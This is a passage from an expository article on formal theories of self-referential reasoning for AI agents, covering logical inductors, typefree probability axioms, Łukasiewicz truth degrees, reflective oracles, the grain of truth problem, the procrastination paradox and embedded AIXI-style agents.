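A computable reasoner therefore has to give up coherence, at least temporarily. Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) for a share that pays one dollar if φ is true, while a separate process slowly lists theorems. Their logical induction criterion requires, roughly, that no efficiently computable trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits at these prices. Traders must respond continuously to prices, and each day's trades involve only finitely many sentences. Under these conditions, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the finite-dimensional relative of the theorem behind the 2013 result, guarantees that there are prices at which the day's trades cannot profit. A program can find good enough approximations to these prices by searching.

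Let χₙ be the sentence "the price of χₙ on day n is below 80 cents". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices Pₙ(χₙ) converge to 80 cents. At 70 cents, χₙ would be true and its share would be sure to pay a dollar, so traders would buy it. At 90 cents, χₙ would be false and the share would be sure to pay nothing, so they would sell. The price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

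The outcome resembles the 2013 solution for W, whose probability also equals its threshold, but here the uncertainty is ordinary and involves no infinitesimals. The reasoner is unsure about the distant digits of a number it is computing. Each χₙ is either true or false, and anyone with enough computing power can find out which after day n.

Logical inductors, the reasoners that meet the criterion, also come to know their own probabilities. For any efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, if Pₙ(φₙ) lies between a and b by a small margin, the inductor gives "a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b" a probability near 1 on day n. If Pₙ(φₙ) lies clearly outside that range, it gives the statement a probability near 0. The required margin and the error both shrink to zero over time, but the theorem guarantees nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day.

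Inductors also trust their future beliefs. Roughly, given that it will later assign φ a probability above p, an inductor now assigns φ at least p. This is true only if the threshold is slightly blurred. Let φ be the sentence that φ's own future probability will be below 0.5. Given that this probability will be 0.5 or more, φ is false, so the inductor assigns it almost 0. Given only that the probability will be extremely close to 0.5, the inductor assigns φ about 0.5. This self-trust is closer to what the agent in the Löbian obstacle needed than anything in the 2013 theorem, but it holds only in the long run.

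A logical inductor's prices can be incoherent on any given day, and the known bounds on how fast they improve are poor. Their limit is coherent, but because it is limit-computable, it must violate the Gaifman condition. For any computable function f, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic learns to expect by day n that no proof of up to f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction. Yet its limiting probability that Peano arithmetic is consistent is strictly between 0 and 1, because it never rules out a nonstandard number that encodes a proof of a contradiction.

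### Keeping the standard numbers

Cezary Cieśliński, Leon Horsten and Hannes Leitgeb keep coherence and the standard numbers in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, but give up most self-knowledge. Their system RKf has the usual axioms for finitely additive probability and a rule that whenever the system proves φ, it also proves Pr(φ) = 1. One might want to add that certainty implies certainty of one's certainty:

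if Pr(φ) = 1, then Pr(Pr(φ) = 1) = 1.

The sentence G makes this inconsistent. Suppose Pr(G) = 1. By the new axiom, "Pr(G) = 1" has probability 1, but that statement is equivalent to "not G", so Pr(G) = 0. This contradiction proves that Pr(G) < 1, which is G itself. Since the system has proved G, it also proves Pr(G) = 1, which contradicts Pr(G) < 1.

G also refutes the principle that your probability for φ, conditional on that probability being a, should be a, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen had thought uncontroversial. It is safe to add the converse of the certainty principle, which says that being certain of one's certainty implies being certain. No consistent extension of RKf can prove that everything it proves has probability 1, so replacing truth with certainty in the soundness schema does not remove the Löbian obstacle.

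The proof about certainty depends on making the principle an axiom, because the rule then makes the reasoner certain of the axiom's consequences. The principle might still be true of a reasoner that is not certain of it, much as the outer reflection principle is true of a P that rejects the inner one.

RKf has an interpretation in the standard numbers. A stronger system, which adds a version of the Gaifman condition as an axiom, does not. It is consistent but ω-inconsistent, meaning that, for some property, it proves that some number has the property but also proves, for each particular number, that the number lacks it. The paper treats this as almost as bad as an ordinary contradiction. Its preference for finite additivity is reasonable if the aim is a neutral background theory, but RKf leaves out even the approximate self-knowledge that the 2013 theorem provides.

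Campbell-Moore keeps both introspection and the standard numbers by leaving some probability claims undetermined. She applies Kripke's construction to a set of possible worlds, each with a probability measure representing the agent's beliefs there. In her example, someone draws a ball from an urn with equal numbers of yellow, blue and red balls and tells the agent only that it is not yellow. The first stage settles in each world whether the ball is blue. The second settles that the agent's probability for blue is 1/2, and the third that the agent is certain of this.

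Sentences like G are never settled. More generally, suppose φ is true in worlds with a total probability of 1/3, false in worlds with another 1/3, and unsettled in the rest. Then it is true that φ's probability is at least 0.3 and false that it is at least 0.7, but whether it is at least 0.5 is undetermined. The construction gives φ only a range of probabilities, from 1/3 to 2/3. For the liar sentence, the range is 0 to 1.

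Campbell-Moore states introspection using a truth predicate: if it is true that Pr(φ) ≥ r, then Pr(Pr(φ) ≥ r) = 1. This version is consistent because a claim counts as true only once the construction has settled it. A suitable version of the Gaifman condition also holds if the measures are countably additive. However, "G or not G" no longer has probability 1. Alice, whose promotion depends on her doubting that she will get it, receives the range from 0 to 1, which does not help her decide what to do.

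### Degrees of truth

Demski and a co-author return to truth itself in *Infinitesimally False*, using Jan Łukasiewicz's logic. Each sentence has a degree of truth from 0 to 1, and the degree of "not A" is 1 minus the degree of A. The liar sentence has degree 1/2. These degrees are not probabilities, since in one standard reading of "or", "the liar is true or it is not" also has degree 1/2, but its probability would be 1. "If A then B" is completely true whenever A is no truer than B. Since True(⌜φ⌝) has the same degree as φ, the whole T-schema is completely true.

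If there are only three degrees of truth, a sentence that says it is neither true nor half-true brings the paradox back. When the degrees are all the real numbers from 0 to 1, the logical operations are continuous, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives consistent degrees to any finite set of sentences. The philosopher Hartry Field called this theory in some ways the most successful he had considered, but rejected it because of a result Greg Restall proved in 1994.

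Restall's sentence R says that, for some n, n copies of R joined by a strong form of "and" are together false. Under this "and", shortfalls from complete truth add up, so if R has degree 1 − δ, the n copies together have degree 1 − nδ, or 0 if that is negative. If R is completely true, so is any number of copies joined together, and R should have degree 0. If R falls short by any positive real δ, enough copies joined together have degree 0, and R should have degree 1.

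Demski and his co-author let R fall short of full truth by an infinitesimal δ, and replace "for all numbers" with a range that ends at some infinitely large number N. The lowest degree of truth among the copies is then 1 − Nδ, so R has degree Nδ. Setting this equal to 1 − δ gives δ = 1/(N + 1). This gap is infinitesimal because N is infinite, just as Pr(G) is infinitesimally short of 1 in the 2013 models.

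The paper questions whether this puts truth inside the theory. If quantifiers reach only as far as N, the theory may have fewer numbers than Peano arithmetic. The paper may have described an infinite series of theories, each able to express truth only for smaller ones, which would be Tarski's hierarchy again. The language also cannot contain an exact test for degree 0, since "This sentence has degree 0" is still paradoxical, but it can come arbitrarily close to one.

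Demski says the essay is mostly for fun but suggests it might be useful in interpretability, the study of what AI systems are thinking about. A full account of what an AI's thoughts refer to may need a general theory of meaning. If Tarski's theorem prevents any such theory from applying to itself, people might be able to interpret only systems whose range of meanings is narrower than their own. A theory of truth that covers its own language could remove that limit, though the authors do not claim that theirs is the right one for the purpose.

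## Reflective oracles and agents that predict one another

An agent needs its beliefs about itself to guide its choices, but the outer reflection principle does not ensure this. Gary Drescher showed this in 2013 with the agent that turns down a gamble worth 9 for a sure 5, because the principle does not constrain its beliefs conditional on gambling. Fallenstein had met a similar problem and saw no easy way to strengthen the principle. If the principle also had to hold conditional on the agent taking an inferior action, then under that condition the agent would have accurate beliefs about itself, work out that the action was inferior, and not take it, which contradicts the condition.

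Fallenstein suggested treating a decision problem as a function from actions to payoffs. The agent would then feed each action into the function, without having to ask what else would be true if it turned out to gamble. Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Christiano built agents that choose this way in *Reflective Oracles* (2015), using programs instead of logical sentences.

### Questions about programs

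A reflective oracle O is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs. The programs may flip coins, and they may consult O themselves. Each question consists of a program M, which halts with probability 1 and returns 0 or 1, and a rational number p:

if M returns 1 with probability above p, then O(M, p) = 1;

if M returns 1 with probability below p, then O(M, p) = 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer either way, and it may choose at random each time.

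Suppose a program L calls O(L, 0.5) and returns the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability q, L returns 1 with probability 1 − q. If q is below 0.5, L returns 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 1, which contradicts q being below 0.5. If q is above 0.5, L returns 1 less than half the time, so the oracle must always answer 0, which is also a contradiction. Only q = 0.5 is consistent, and L then returns 1 exactly half the time.

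With a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning gives a program that returns 1 with probability 0.3 and an oracle that answers 1 with probability 0.7. Christiano's logic has the same numbers for W, the sentence "You assign this sentence a probability below 30%". The oracle's random answers take the place of the infinitesimal differences between models in that logic.

This freedom at the threshold is essential. The cryptography paper *EFI Pairs Without One-Way Puzzles* (2026) uses an oracle that gives the exact digits of a program's output probability. No such oracle can cover programs that consult it, since a program could look up its own probability and then behave in a way that contradicts it. The paper therefore ranks the programs and lets each one query the oracle only about programs of lower rank, much as Tarski ranked languages.

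Fallenstein's first version of the idea, partly inspired by Christiano's reflection principle, was about sentences of set theory. It worked only for sentences that, if true of one oracle, are also true of all sufficiently similar oracles. Programs that halt have this property automatically, because they consult the oracle only finitely many times, so a small enough change in the oracle barely affects their output. The existence proof can then use Kakutani's theorem, as the 2013 proof did.

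Asking about programs also removes the nonstandard numbers. The counterpart of the sentence G is a program that returns 1 unless the oracle answers that the program's probability of returning 1 is at least 1. The program always returns 1, and the oracle always answers 0, which is correct because 0 here means only "at most 1". Christiano's P, by contrast, assigned probability 1 to the false statement "Pr(G) < 1".

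The drawback is that a reflective oracle assigns no probability to most mathematical statements, including the consistency of Peano arithmetic. Its answers about programs that may run forever are also partly arbitrary. An agent can ask it what a successor's program would do, but cannot use it to establish that the successor's proof system is sound.

### How an agent chooses

Suppose an agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a utility function u with values between 0 and 1. Fallenstein and her co-authors define a program E that simulates the outcome of each action and returns 1 with probability

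(u(outcome of action 1) − u(outcome of action 0) + 1) / 2.

E returns 1 with probability above 1/2 exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility. The agent therefore queries O(E, 1/2) and takes the action the oracle returns. If action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities 1 and 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle returns 0 and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more than two actions can compare them in pairs.

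This also handles Drescher's gamble. A program can replace the sentence H. It queries the oracle about whether it returns 1 with probability above 0.1, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. It must return 1 with probability exactly 0.1, so a gamble that pays 10 whenever it returns 0 is worth 9. If action 1 is the gamble and utility is a tenth of the payoff, E returns 1 with probability 0.7, so the agent gambles. The value of 9 doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to gamble.

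The agent could not replace the oracle by simulating the world many times and averaging the results. If the world contained another agent doing the same, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. Asking the oracle avoids this regress because the question refers to E without running it.

In Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the second player chooses heads with probability above 1/2. Then the first player does better with heads and always chooses it. But then the second player does better with tails and should always choose it, which contradicts the assumption. A probability below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction, so the second player must choose heads exactly half the time, and so must the first. Both players are then indifferent between heads and tails,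 and the oracle's random answers serve as their coin flips.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that in any game between such agents, the oracle answers their questions correctly if and only if they play a Nash equilibrium. Every equilibrium also comes from some reflective oracle. If two drivers must both keep left or both keep right, then with one oracle both keep left, and with another both keep right. The theory does not determine which oracle the agents have, so it does not explain how they settle on one equilibrium.

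These agents also defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. They defect even against exact copies of themselves, because each evaluates its own action while holding the other's fixed. Fallenstein acknowledged this behavior and did not present it as desirable.

### The grain of truth problem

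So far, the agents have known each other's programs. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn instead. They proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game eventually come close to an approximate Nash equilibrium if each player's initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability to the strategies the others actually use. The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies such that, when all players spread their beliefs over the class and respond optimally, their own strategies also belong to it.

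A small class of strategies can contain a best response to uncertainty over its own members. One example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a chosen round or until another player defects, and then defect forever. The class of all computable strategies is more interesting, but the best response to a mixture of all of them need not be computable.

Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proposed a much larger class in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), consisting of all strategies that a program can carry out with one fixed reflective oracle. Some programs sometimes fail to halt and so do not fully specify a strategy, but the oracle's answers fill in the missing probabilities, so every program yields a proper strategy. Another program with the same oracle can mix over all these strategies, so the mixture is also in the class.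 A best response to the mixture is in the class too, because an agent can find one by using the oracle to compare actions.

If the players don't know the rules of the game either, a Bayesian player that responds optimally to its beliefs may avoid an action forever because it might do permanent damage, and so never learn that the action is safe. The 2016 paper uses Thompson sampling, in which the player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. This makes the player explore enough to learn, and for any margin ε, the probability that its strategy is within ε of the best response tends to 1 over time.

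In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (August 2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues found that the earlier paper had not correctly proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. They proved one for known repeated games, in which ordinary Bayesian players converge without Thompson sampling. They also gave fuller proofs for unknown games, where a player may start without knowing that other players exist. All of these strategies can be limit-computable because some reflective oracles are.

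Several theorems had suggested that no such result was possible. John Nachbar's theorem assumes, roughly, that for every randomizing strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that always chooses actions the randomizing strategy would take with appreciable probability. The new class violates this assumption because it contains a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program would do and does the opposite. Any deterministic strategy in the class is the t-th program for some t, and in round t it chooses an action that the contrary strategy never takes.

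Another objection, from Dean Foster and Peyton Young, is that if one adds a tiny random real number to each payoff, players are almost never exactly indifferent, so they have no reason to randomize. In Matching Pennies they must then either mispredict each other or pass up a sure win. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable, so it cannot accommodate arbitrary real payoffs. They add that the way the oracle completes programs that fail to halt can shift the players' beliefs enough to make the two actions exactly equal in value. This answer is correct, but it makes equilibrium depend on an oracle that adjusts everyone's beliefs to produce exact ties.

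All the players must also share the same oracle, an assumption that Wyeth and his co-authors find hard to justify. They think it makes more sense for a single agent predicting itself, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of one mind. The theorem shows that equilibrium is possible among reasoners who can all predict one another, but it gives little reason to expect equilibrium among strangers. For example, someone who notices that an opponent in rock, paper, scissors usually plays rock will play paper rather than follow the equilibrium strategy.

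### The procrastination paradox

In a thought experiment, each agent in an endless sequence can press a button or leave it to its successors. Their only goal is for somebody to press it eventually. Each agent trusts the next, and reasons that the button will get pressed whether or not it acts now. If every agent reasons this way and leaves the button to the next, nobody presses it.

Reflective oracles do not prevent this. Let Bᵢ be a program that returns 1 if agent i or any later agent presses the button. Agent i must press if the probability that Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1 is below 1, and otherwise may press or not. Since Bᵢ cannot wait for infinitely many agents to act, it uses the oracle's answers to simulate the result of "agent i presses or Bᵢ₊₁ returns 1".

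Suppose some Bᵢ returns 1 with probability below 1. Then so does Bᵢ₊₁, because Bᵢ returns 1 whenever Bᵢ₊₁ does. Agent i must therefore press, so Bᵢ returns 1 with certainty, which contradicts the assumption. Hence every Bᵢ returns 1 with certainty, and no agent is obliged to press. The oracle's answer about each program is correct given its answer about the next, even if no agent ever presses the button.

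Christiano's logic fails in a similar way, although the proof differs because a sentence can refer to all future agents at once. His P can assign probability 1 to the claim that some number has a property while assigning probability 0 to the claim that any particular number has it. In the same way, an agent may be certain that a later agent will press the button, though no particular agent will.

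The agents' reasoning resembles an induction with no base case, so one solution is to add a base case. If there are only finitely many agents, the last one cannot pass the task on. Alternatively, the first agent could start a countdown that each successor has to continue, so that one of them presses the button before the countdown reaches zero. Either approach works, but gives up on an unlimited series of agents that each trust the next.

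Fallenstein suggested restricting the agents' utilities so that sufficiently late actions can make only a small difference. An agent can then estimate the value of a plan to any accuracy by looking a finite number of steps ahead, which rules out an error that the agents pass along forever. Wyeth and colleagues make an assumption of this kind when they discount future rewards. This assumption is less suitable for someone who thinks the survival of civilization matters as much in the distant future as now. Another proposal gives every successor some chance of failing to press, so waiting always carries a risk.

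Some readers doubted that the paradox needed solving, since no real sequence of agents is infinite. Others replied that a person sees at once that somebody has to press the button, and that a theory of reasoning is incomplete if it fails to reach this conclusion. The paradox at least shows that each agent can have consistent beliefs about the next while all of them are wrong about the outcome.

### Agents that predict themselves

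Much of the recent work builds on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses actions that maximize expected reward. But AIXI is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains a second AIXI. Reflective oracles allow a version of AIXI whose hypotheses include environments containing other agents like it.

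In November 2025, a team led by researchers at Google went further in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025). In this framework, an agent predicts its own actions along with everything else, and its hypotheses describe whole universes that contain the agent. Reflective oracles guarantee that the true universe, including the agent, can be among these hypotheses. Wyeth (2025) had combined similar ideas a few months earlier in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*.

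Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what others will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, cooperating is a sign that the copy will too, so the agent cooperates where the 2015 agents would defect. Meulemans and his co-authors argue that a preference for simple hypotheses encourages this kind of reasoning. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so the agent initially expects others to resemble it.

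The agents converge to what the paper calls an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each does the best it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about what its actions reveal. This brings back a version of Drescher's problem, because experience corrects an agent's predictions about the actions it takes, but its beliefs about what would follow from an action it never takes can stay wrong. Meulemans and colleagues also define an equilibrium based on the true similarities between agents, but they guarantee convergence only to the subjective kind.

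*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) studies prediction without actions. Solomonoff induction, the prediction method AIXI relies on, predicts a sequence of bits by weighting all computable hypotheses by simplicity. Its best predictor is harder to compute than those hypotheses. Adding a deterministic oracle makes more hypotheses available, but the best predictor is again harder to compute than they are. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor, ξ, is one of its own hypotheses.

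Suppose every even bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable rule. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn the pattern in the even bits. They chose the odd bits based on the predictor's own forecasts, so that the probability it assigned to the correct even bits did not converge to 1.

ξ does learn the rule. Consider a hypothesis that copies ξ's forecasts for the odd bits and applies the rule to the even ones. It is computable from ξ, so it is one of the hypotheses that ξ takes into account. No such hypothesis can outperform ξ by more than a fixed amount in total, where the penalty for each bit is −log of the probability that the forecast gave it. On the odd bits the two have equal penalties, and on the even bits the hypothesis has none. Therefore

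the sum of −log ξ(correct bit) over all even positions ≤ C,

for some constant C that depends on the length of the rule's description. An infinite sum of nonnegative terms can stay below C only if the terms shrink to zero, so the probability that ξ gives to the correct even bit approaches 1.

Kusum extends the argument to rules that only confine a probability to a range, and proves that ξ is calibrated on every sequence. If ξ keeps making forecasts near 70%, about 70% of the bits with those forecasts turn out to be 1. Logical inductors have similar properties, but their convergence guarantees require extra conditions on how soon the answers become available.

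### Who works on this now

MIRI, where the idea began, now concentrates on policy and describes its remaining alignment work as a fairly small part of what it does. In 2024 it announced that its own alignment research and the wider field's had gone too slowly and that such research was "extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe". According to a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, AFFINE, a network for research on the foundations of agency, had applied for funding on behalf of several former members, but it received relatively little, and researchers still seemed likely to apply individually.

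The research now continues at AIXI Labs, which Wyeth and Aram Ebtekar announced in July 2026. The two mentored Kusum's project, and their funders include the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. They want to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI could be catastrophic, and to develop safeguards for idealized agents and then adapt them to systems based on language models. Their open questions include how best to model agents that reason about themselves as they improve.

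They believe that AI agents trained to pursue long-term rewards will come to resemble AIXI as they become more capable, though they concede this needs a more rigorous argument. One critic replied that a theoretical sequence of agents might converge this way, but saw little reason to expect it of systems trained by current methods. Wyeth, who increasingly thinks superintelligence may arrive soon, is shifting from curiosity-driven work on the foundations of agency to more direct safety research.
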